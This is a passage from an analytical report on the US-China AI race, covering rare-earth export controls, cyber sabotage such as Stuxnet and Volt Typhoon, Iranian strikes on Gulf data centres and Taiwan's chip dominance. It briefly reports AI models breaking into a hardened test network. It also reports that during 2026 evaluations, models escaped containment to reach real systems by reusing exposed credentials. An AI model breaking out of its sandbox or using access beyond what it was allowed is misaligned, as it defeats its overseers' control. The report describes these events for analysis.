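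A mineral shortage can also delay AI by less time than the shortage lasts. Say the leading country has 10 units of computing capacity and normally adds 10 a year. If a shortage cut chip production by a fifth for two years, the country would end up with 26 units instead of 30, putting it a little under five months behind schedule. That delay is shorter than the six-to-nine-month lead that Dan Wang thought American models had. A complete halt in chip production for two years would be far more serious, but nothing in the yttrium shortage suggests that a fab would have to close for that long.

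### Does the weapon weaken with use?

China informally stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a territorial dispute. The embargo was brief, but some estimates suggest that prices rose tenfold, and Japan began paying for supplies elsewhere. The trading house Sojitz started working with the Australian miner Lynas in 2011, so that Lynas could refine Australian ore in Malaysia for Japanese buyers. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) predicts the same pattern on a larger scale, because each time China exploits its position, other countries have more reason to accept short-term costs and find new suppliers, which reduces China's leverage.

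Japan's later experience is less encouraging. China still supplied 80% of Japan's rare-earth imports when it tightened its controls again in January 2026, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions*. Some of Japan's other suppliers also depended on China. Japan gets 32% of its rare-earth metals from Vietnam, but CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* notes that China bought all the rare-earth oxides Vietnam produced in 2022 for its own processing and factories. Japan's magnet makers are the largest outside China and still rely overwhelmingly on Chinese heavy rare earths, according to Business Recorder's *China's rare earths curbs extend pressure on supply to Japan* (2026).

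Heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, are scarcer than light ones and harder to separate. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate them. Yttrium usually occurs with heavy rare earths. Lynas began supplying Japan with dysprosium and terbium only in October 2025, fourteen years after their partnership began, and it still did not supply yttrium a year later.

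| Project | Position in November 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Supplying dysprosium and terbium to Japan | Yttrium by 2028 |
| USA Rare Earth, Colorado | First yttrium oxide delivered for customer tests | Adjust the process and pass certification |
| USA Rare Earth, Brazil | Commercial shipments of mixed rare earths | Separate the yttrium from the mixture |
| Solvay, France | Supply contract signed with a Brazilian mine | First raw material in 2028 |
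| Shin-Etsu, Japan | Refinery for 16 rare earths planned | Build it, for at least 35 billion yen |

Production announcements have been a poor guide to output. ReElement Technologies of Indiana told Reuters in November 2025 that it would be producing yttrium oxide at a rate of 200 tonnes a year by December and 400 tonnes by March. The higher rate would have met most American demand. A year later, the European price had more than quadrupled, which suggests that far too little new yttrium from any source had reached the market.

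Investors have good reason to be cautious about new refineries, because China can issue more licences and bring the price down before a refinery has earned back its costs. Molycorp, then the main American rare-earth producer, went bankrupt in 2015 after the prices that had justified its expansion collapsed. USA Rare Earth now has a fifteen-year contract with minimum prices for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, all used in magnets. Yttrium, which is in the shortest supply, has no such guarantee. 王 attributes the difference to steadier demand for magnets.

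### Whose controls will last longer?

Camba argues that American chip controls will stay effective longer than China's mineral export curbs. A mineral ban does most of its damage at the start, before buyers adapt. Chips, however, keep improving, so a Chinese company that finds a substitute for one Nvidia chip soon falls behind the next. He also thinks a mineral ban is imprecise because it raises prices for China's own manufacturers, while chip controls can target particular levels of performance.

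The last point is the strongest. Yttrium oxide from Colorado will be as good as equally pure oxide from Jiangxi, and it will not be obsolete in two years. A country that builds enough refineries has solved the problem permanently, whereas a country shut out of advanced chipmaking has to catch up with technology that keeps improving.

Yttrium is a counterexample to Camba's claim about precision, though. Its price in China was about $9 a kilogram in November 2026, up from $7 a year earlier, while foreign buyers were paying more than $1,000. The controls kept material at home and gave Chinese manufacturers a large cost advantage. China can also choose which foreign companies get licences, which makes its controls more selective than a general ban.

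The opposing view is that the alternatives will come too late. The briefing *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* does not expect most new projects to reach full scale until about 2035, and it finds no commercial substitute for heavy rare earths in most uses that need heat-resistant magnets. It also points out that Washington has had to negotiate for minerals. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that China would address American shortages of yttrium, scandium and other minerals. China exported no yttrium oxide to the United States in May or June, and only some in July.

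The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Camba himself says that heavy rare earths will be slow to replace, and that new projects could reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they reach their planned capacity. He is probably right about the long run, but many people expect AGI within a decade, and a race for dominance could be over before the refineries are finished. Chip controls have also partly begun to lose their effect. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Washington introduced them piecemeal, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment and set up shell companies.

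For the next few years, the United States and China can each hurt the other, but in different ways. American controls already limit how much computing power Chinese labs can get. China's mineral controls have raised costs and won concessions, but they have not yet measurably reduced American labs' computing power. To do that, Beijing would have to stop exporting finished powders, parts and magnets as well as raw materials, keep them from leaking through third countries, and accept losing its foreign suppliers and customers for a year or more.

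## Could cyberattack or covert sabotage stop a rival's AI project?

Cyberattack and covert sabotage could probably delay a rival's AI project by weeks or months, but they are unlikely to stop it. Unlike mineral curbs, they can affect chips already running. Their main weakness is that AI work is fairly easy to copy and move. An attacker who wrecks a data centre's cooling system does not destroy the model, the training data or what the researchers know.

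An attack causes delay if it makes the rival reach a capability later, and denial only if the rival never reaches it or reaches it too late to matter. Suppose a state is nine months behind, each successful attack sets the leader back two months, and both sides otherwise progress at the same pace. The follower would need five successful attacks to catch up, and the leader will improve its defences after each one it notices.

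### What could an attacker damage?

Stealing a model does not slow its developer. It helps the thief catch up, but the thief still needs compute to run the model, and the stolen copy becomes dated when the developer trains a successor.

Interfering with a training run delays the developer. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. If a company saves a copy every day and the run crashes on day 60, it loses at most a day's work plus the repair time. If a hidden fault begins on day 20 and nobody notices until day 60, the company loses 40 days' work plus the time needed to find the cause. Hidden damage is worse but harder to achieve, because the attacker has to spoil the model without affecting the tests developers run during training.

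If an attack disabled one of a company's three equally powerful data centres for six months, the company would lose two months' worth of its total computing. It could run its most important project on the other two and delay other work, though this would be harder if the project needed one very large site.

| Attack | Plausible delay to the victim | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model | None | The thief needs compute to use it |
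| Degrading a training run | Hours or days if noticed at once, weeks if hidden | Saved copies and regular tests |
| Disabling a data centre | Days if only software fails, months if cooling or electrical equipment breaks | Other sites and rented computing |
| Cutting the power supply | Hours or days, or months if large equipment needs replacing | Generators and other sites |
| Tampering with parts or holding them up | Weeks to months, mostly at new sites | Inspection, spares and other suppliers |

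These delays are rough estimates based on how long repairs take. The best measurements of sabotage against a strategic technology come from Iran's nuclear programme.

### How much did Stuxnet delay Iran?

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. CBS News reported that many security experts suspect the United States and Israel created it.

The most detailed public estimates come from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Dawn reported that the plant had about 9,000, so this was roughly one in nine.

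In a February 2011 update quoted by Iran Times, the same three analysts concluded that Stuxnet had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months and helped slow the plant's expansion. But they said it had not stopped or even delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. They thought the limited damage showed that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack might be harder than commonly assumed.

Other estimates of the delay are much higher, such as the one to two years given by the website phreak-fm (2026). Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing, which suggests little or no delay, but its enrichment capacity grew more slowly than it might have. Converting that slower growth into years of delay requires guessing how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm. The finding about the uranium stock needs no such guess and is better supported,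 but it covers only one part of the programme.

It is also unclear how much of the trouble at Natanz Stuxnet caused. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, and the plant was already performing poorly. When enrichment there stopped for a time in November 2010, Albright, Stricker and Walrond could only ask whether Stuxnet was responsible (*IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, 2010).

Some of the harm did not show up in output. ISIS thought Iran might have had enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. On that estimate, with 9,000 installed and 1,000 broken, Iran could build another 2,000 to 5,000, compared with 3,000 to 6,000 if none had broken. The worm may therefore have cut the number Iran could still add by between a sixth and a third. David Albright, one of the three analysts, also thought the worm had damaged Iranian confidence.

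Sabotage that destroyed AI chips would probably do more lasting harm in China than in the United States. An American company that lost a tenth of its chips could order more from Nvidia, although it might have to wait. American export controls would make it much harder for a Chinese company to replace its losses.

A saboteur who wants to stay hidden also has to limit the damage. An earlier version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, kept the plant's operators unaware of what was happening. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this version could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. That approach suits a nuclear programme that takes a decade or more, but it would be much less useful against an AI company that might reach a decisive capability within months.

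Iran's enemies had to keep attacking its nuclear programme, and in April 2021 an explosion and blackout hit Natanz. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that power is easy to restore, but that a sudden cut that also disabled the backup supply would have destroyed some centrifuges. AI chips have no fast-spinning rotors and usually survive a loss of power, so a blackout alone would do less lasting harm to a data centre.

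In June 2025, about fifteen years after Stuxnet broke the centrifuges at Natanz, Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other sites. Albright and Faragasso judged in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back significantly. The earlier sabotage had delayed the programme without denying Iran the ability to enrich uranium. Iran still had no bomb when the strikes began, but diplomacy and its own choices may explain that just as well as sabotage does.

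### Why copies limit the harm

A trained model is a set of files, so a company can keep copies in several places, including offline storage. An attacker would have to find and destroy every copy to deny the company its model. Even then, the researchers would know which methods had worked and could train a replacement faster than they trained the original.

However, keeping more copies at more sites to guard against sabotage also gives spies more to steal. A company worried about espionage will keep few copies and let few people use them. Encryption eases this conflict, but the company then has to protect the keys from both theft and destruction.

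Computing power is much harder to duplicate than a model. Companies do not leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle in case a site fails, so a company that lost one would have to take capacity from customers or other research. It could tolerate that for a few months in an ordinary race. During an intelligence explosion, the AI systems doing the research would run on the same chips, so losing a third of the chips would slow the research. If the follower were only weeks behind, even a short delay might let it take the lead.

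### Has China prepared to sabotage American infrastructure?

The best-documented preparation for sabotage is by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government and its allies link to the Chinese state. The group has been breaking into organisations in Guam and the mainland United States since mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). In May 2023, Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

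In February 2024, American agencies went further in a joint advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, which confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers' targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to reach and disrupt operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

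The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now says Chinese hackers have access they could use to "disrupt and destroy" such systems, The Washington Times (2026) reported in May. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) in January described the purpose of this access as leverage China could use to coerce the United States or delay its decisions in a crisis.

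Officials and researchers disagree about how much of this access China still has. Kristina Walter, a senior official at the National Security Agency, argued that the campaign had failed to keep its access (HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*). But the security company Dragos found the group attacking American utilities throughout 2025 and warned that some breaches might never be discovered (The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*).

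More recent evidence supports Dragos. In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, reported that Volt Typhoon had kept operating after the FBI disrupted one of its networks in early 2024. The group now routes its attacks through hijacked devices that it replaces every day. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including power, water and telecoms organisations. The lab's lead researcher said the network was hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down". *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the intrusions also reached Energy Department facilities.

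Bamber and Shelley describe the likely purpose of this access as disrupting vital services during a conflict over Taiwan, and none of this shows that China has prepared an attack on American AI. But data centres depend on the same electricity, water and telecoms companies, so China could use the access against AI too. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Congress in April 2026 that data centres were among the industries facing unique threats (Montgomery (2026)).

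### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had, without human help, broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

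The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building and securing the network, and did not plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

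The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The missing safeguards matter least here, because a state could use its own model or a stolen one. The absence of defenders matters more, because a real security team might notice an intruder during those 15 hours and cut off its access.

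David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An AI agent can easily tell whether a break-in has worked and, if it hasn't, try something else. Success is harder to judge in defence, and a mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

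When Chismon made this argument in September, there was no visible rise in attacks to support it. By November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools already available to ordinary criminals, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The increase shows that AI makes ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, but it reveals less about attacks on well-defended targets.

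Defenders have gained too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The AI Security Institute used AI models to search its own cloud systems for two weeks, and found and fixed a serious error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

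For now, attackers probably benefit more than defenders overall, because finding a flaw is quicker than repairing every system that contains it. Leading AI companies are better placed than most targets because they can check their own networks with their newest models before anyone else has access to them. A power company with old control equipment cannot adapt nearly as fast, and an attacker can succeed if either company's defenses fail.

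The country with the best models gets the best hacking tools first. If Chinese models remain several months behind, American agencies could have an advantage in both sabotage and defence for much of that time. That advantage could alarm Beijing, whose security minister has already warned about what American models can do.

### How well could an AI company resist a state?

Companies keep the details of their security secret, so outsiders have to judge it mostly from indirect evidence, such as OpenAI's ratings of its own models. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction (OpenAI). OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and the AI Security Institute's results support it. An AI company's network is a well-defended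 real system, so a state with a comparable model might be able to get into one.

The companies have also had trouble containing their own models. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents suggest that companies with some of the world's best AI researchers can still make simple security mistakes, though they do not show how the companies would fare against Chinese intelligence.

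A state could use methods that the Zero Energy test did not include, such as recruiting employees, gaining access to suppliers and working for months. The company would have guards, security staff and probably help from its own government. It seems safest to assume that a capable state could get in somewhere. It would still have to stay unnoticed and reach the systems that control training or cooling, which a careful company would keep separate from its office network.

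Much of the risk to an AI company lies outside it, because other firms supply its electricity, make its cooling equipment and sometimes own its buildings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA now advises operators of critical infrastructure to assume that in a conflict, outside connections will be unreliable and attackers "will have some access" to their control systems. CISA wants operators to practise isolating those systems and recovering from damage. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND study (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), also recommends making infrastructure more resilient. For an AI company, this might mean checking that it can restart a large training run at another site after losing the first.

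### Would the victim know what had happened?

A spy and a saboteur can use the same access, so a company that finds an intruder may not know which it has found. The American agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose partly from its targets, since a water utility has few secrets worth stealing. That reasoning does not work for an AI company, which has models and research that any rival would want. An intruder who came to copy a model could later receive orders to damage it.

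Accidents make sabotage harder to recognise. Large data centres have frequent hardware failures, and training runs can go wrong for ordinary technical reasons. Suppose a site averages ten serious failures a month. If the failures are independent, it will have fourteen or more by chance in about one month out of seven. The company could not conclude much from one such month, so an attacker could cause a few extra failures without raising suspicion. Four extra failures a month over a whole year would be much harder to dismiss as chance.

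Uncertainty about what caused the damage can protect an attacker from retaliation, but it can also lead a victim to blame a rival for an accident. Capable AI agents add another possible cause. A company that finds commands its staff didn't give would have to work out whether they came from a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or one of its own models.

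## What happened when data centres were bombed in the Gulf?

Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same day. According to an analysis from Georgia Tech, this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Amazon Web Services is the world's largest cloud provider and rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. Most of the three sites were still offline in mid-September.

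These attacks are the best evidence so far of what bombing does to a data centre, but much weaker evidence of whether a state would bomb one to stop a rival's AI.

### Did Iran mean to hit Bahrain?

Amazon first said only that "objects" had hit a data centre in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire", 404 Media reported. It gave the time as about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Many accounts place the strikes before dawn, possibly by mistaking Pacific time for local time. On 2 March Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that one had struck "in close proximity" to a third site, in Bahrain (W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*).

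Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, however, attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike, though it considers the UAE hits very likely deliberate. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether Iran narrowly missed the Bahrain site or was aiming at something else.

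The evidence is better for later attacks on Bahrain.

| Date in 2026 | Site | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Amazon confirmed direct hits |
| 1 March | Amazon site, Bahrain | Amazon confirmed damage from a strike nearby |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah data centre, Tehran | Press report of a missile, apparently American or Israeli |
| 1 April | Site hosting Amazon equipment, Bahrain | Bahrain confirmed a fire at an unnamed company after an Iranian attack |
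| 2 April | Oracle data centre, Dubai | Iranian claim |
| 21 to 24 July | Two Amazon sites, Bahrain | Iranian claim, and satellite images of damage |

The April attack came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies in the region (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). Kanchwala (2026), in *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*, reported that the telecoms company Batelco ran the site. The Guards then said they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026).

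Heavy fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. On 24 July they said they had destroyed the remaining buildings, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg showed damage at Amazon's sites in Zallaq and Askar but not its extent (OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). So Iran almost certainly attacked Amazon's Bahrain sites on purpose in July, and probably did so on 1 April. The damage on 1 March looks more like a near miss or an accident.

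Less is known about the strikes in Tehran. Bank Sepah is state-run, and the attribution of the missile to the United States or Israel is tentative. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites the nonprofit Holistic Resilience, which counted at least two data centres hit in the city.

### What were Iran's reasons?

Iran's stated reasons changed from one attack to the next. In March, Fars said the aim was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In April, the Guards said they were retaliating for assassinations of Iranians. In July, they said they were responding to an American attack on the building site of the Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026). They also accused Amazon of gathering intelligence for the US military.

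The accusation has some basis. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, running on Amazon's cloud, during the war. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) concludes that Washington made the Gulf sites targets by mixing civilian and military computing. But Amazon's cloud has 39 regions worldwide, and there is no public evidence that any military used the buildings Iran hit. The Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases.

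RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew what the data centres were running. They suggest it wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life. The Georgia Tech analysis adds a simpler possibility, that Iran hit the data centres because they were large, fragile and undefended. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE and Bahrain, and only four hit data centres.

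Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, gives AI a larger role, arguing that Iran meant to create hesitation about the UAE's plans for AI infrastructure. A video that Iran's armed forces released in April gives his argument some support, because it threatened Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and others. But The Next Web (2026) describes that threat as conditional, which suggests that Iran was threatening the project to deter further attacks. Scaring investors away from the Gulf would hurt the UAE's economy without doing much to slow the leading American labs.

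### Damage and repair

The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. About 60 Amazon services went down. People in the UAE lost access to banking, payment, taxi and delivery apps. The disruption stayed local, unlike some of Amazon's past software failures, which caused outages around the world (Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*).

Amazon divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one zone. If a zone fails, customers who have spread their work across the region can carry on in the others. But the zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other, and an enemy can attack several at once. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to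 CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon has not disclosed how much data the rest lost. It was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months" (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

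The six and a half months offline are an imperfect measure of how long repairs take. Bahrain's sites were attacked again in April and July, though BTW Media notes that the Bahrain region was already down before the July missiles. The UAE is a somewhat better guide, because the known damage to Amazon's sites there dates from March. Even there, Amazon had good reason not to install expensive new servers while the war could flare up again, although it could afford them, with $220 billion of investment planned for 2026.

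Amazon's customers could move because other regions had room for them. An AI developer with copies of its models elsewhere might still find no spare capacity large enough for its main training run.

### Protecting data centres from air attack

The guards, fences and cameras at most data centres are no use against drones, and the cooling units and generators often stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

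The UAE is revising its plans for its largest AI project, a 5-gigawatt campus led by the Emirati company G42, according to six people familiar with the project who spoke to Reuters. The original plan put the whole campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but four of the six expected a network of sites across the country instead (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. Some buildings might go underground, and those with the most sensitive data might go inside mountains.

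Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Construction there is expected to continue with some added protection. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has already attacked. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect the cost.

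Each kind of protection has limits. If 5 gigawatts were spread over ten equal sites, destroying one would remove a tenth of the capacity, but the owner would have to defend all ten and link them well enough to work together on large training runs. Burying a data centre protects the chips better than it keeps them running. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a 1-gigawatt site would still have to release about a gigawatt of heat through equipment that reaches the surface. Drones could wreck that equipment and shut the site down, but the chips would survive and the owner could restart them after replacing the cooling.

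Air defence has to be extremely good if a single drone can close a site. If an attacker sends 40 drones and the defences have a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest, the chance that none gets through is about 13%. With a 99% chance of stopping each drone, it rises to 67%. Spare cooling and power make the first hit less serious.

War risk also makes a site harder to finance. Insurers may charge more for data centres within Iran's reach, and ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage. Leeds Beckett University (2026) has asked whether a company like Amazon could instead claim compensation under an investment treaty.

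OpenAI was expected to take 1 gigawatt, a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war is probably not the whole explanation, since the plan was announced in May 2025, nine months before the fighting began. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

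Soliman wrote in May that Iran's attempt to create hesitation had failed, and in July Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* found no sign of a large-scale retreat by investors. That conclusion looks slightly early given the news in September that the UAE is redesigning its main AI project because of the attacks, although it has not given up its AI plans.

### When may a state attack a data centre in war?

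The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that the law of war has no separate category for objects with both civilian and military uses. A data centre is a civilian object, which an enemy may not attack, unless it qualifies as a military objective. The accepted definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the same rule binds them as customary law.

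A data centre is a military objective if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or disabling it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" here means intended future use. Just Security's analysis implies these results:

| What the data centre does | Military objective? |
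|---|---|
| Processes intelligence or runs targeting software for forces in the war | Yes |
| Holds staff records for civilian officials with no military role | No |
| Trained a military model before the war, with no further military use | No |
| Belongs to a company with a military contract, but does no military work itself | No |

The attacker must apply this test before it fires and, on the prevailing view, must treat the site as civilian if in doubt. The Intercept (2026) quotes the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who says legality depends on what "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is doing. An attacker would find this hard to establish because cloud companies do not publish who uses which building and can quickly move work between regions.

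Even a military objective is off limits if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States disagree about what counts as civilian harm. If 5% of the servers in a building work for an army and the rest serve banks and hospitals, the United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective, so the loss of the civilian servers does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that this loss does count, and that the attacker must also look for a less destructive method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone. Civilian deaths and injuries count under both views. If the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying the building gains the attacker less, which makes the same civilian harm harder to justify.

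Iran's attacks of 1 March look unlawful on the public evidence. If no military was using the UAE sites or was about to, they were civilian objects. Iran's explanation weakens its case, because a state may not bomb a building to find out whether it is a military objective. Secret evidence of military use could change that conclusion.

SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, and that governments and companies should take precautions to keep them from becoming such targets. The obvious precaution is to keep military computing in separate buildings. This would give civilian sites a stronger claim to protection, but it would also make the military sites easier for an enemy to identify.

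During a war, a state would have a good legal case for bombing a rival's AI lab if the lab was running systems for the rival's armed forces. Fear of what the lab's next model might do would be a poor case, because a hypothetical advantage is not enough. Outside a war, the state would first have to justify using force at all under the UN Charter, which is a separate and usually harder test.

### Would the United States or China do the same?

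Iran was already under heavy bombardment when it attacked Amazon's data centres, so hitting a few more targets added little to the danger it faced. But if China or the United States attacked the other's data centres in peacetime, the attack itself could start a war. Neither Iran nor the two countries whose territory it hit had nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on Colossus 2 in Tennessee or Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power.

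The distances would also be different. The UAE is just across the Gulf from Iran, within easy range of cheap drones. To reach Tennessee, China would need long-range missiles, or agents inside the United States to launch drones.

The outage in the Gulf does not appear to have delayed AI development. Nobody is known to have been training a frontier model at the damaged sites, and no AI developer has reported losing time because of the damage. An attack on a leading lab's main cluster would slow AI research far more, but it would also give the lab's government much more reason to retaliate.

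American data centres abroad fall somewhere in between. If OpenAI does take a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi, an enemy could destroy much of an American lab's computing power without attacking American soil. The enemy might expect a milder response than for bombing a data centre in Tennessee, but it might be wrong, especially if Americans were working at the site or at the neighbouring air base.

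## Would anyone attack Taiwan's chip plants to slow a rival's AI?

China is unlikely to attack Taiwan's chip plants just to slow American AI. Losing a year's supply of Taiwanese chips would set the leading labs back by about five months on current estimates, or longer if research also slowed. To cause that delay, China would have to risk war with the United States and a deep recession at home. China is more likely to blockade or invade Taiwan for political reasons, and either would cut off the same chips. The United States needs the plants for its own AI, so it would have a reason to destroy them only if China were about to capture them.

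### How much of the AI chip supply depends on Taiwan?

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chip production depend on which chips they count. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62% of the world's most advanced processors, based on 2024 factory capacity. That count probably includes Intel and Samsung plants that make few of the leading AI chips. Taiwan's share of AI chips alone is much higher. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, write that Taiwan makes "virtually all" of the chips behind the leading models. Companies that design their own chips often use TSMC too. OpenAI chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

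TSMC also does about 95% of the world's advanced packaging, according to 蕃新聞's *AI命脈掌握在台灣！* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report. TSMC's main packaging method is called CoWoS. The company cannot package chips as fast as customers want them, so packaging already limits how many AI chips the world can produce.

TSMC's plants in Arizona are the main attempt to reduce this dependence. In October 2025, the company was increasing its output of wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips near Phoenix (Marquez, 2025, *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*). The first GB300 chips, a later Blackwell model, came off the line there in July 2026 but still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*).

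Most of the dates below come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The packaging date is TSMC's own target.

| Arizona plant | Position in the second half of 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
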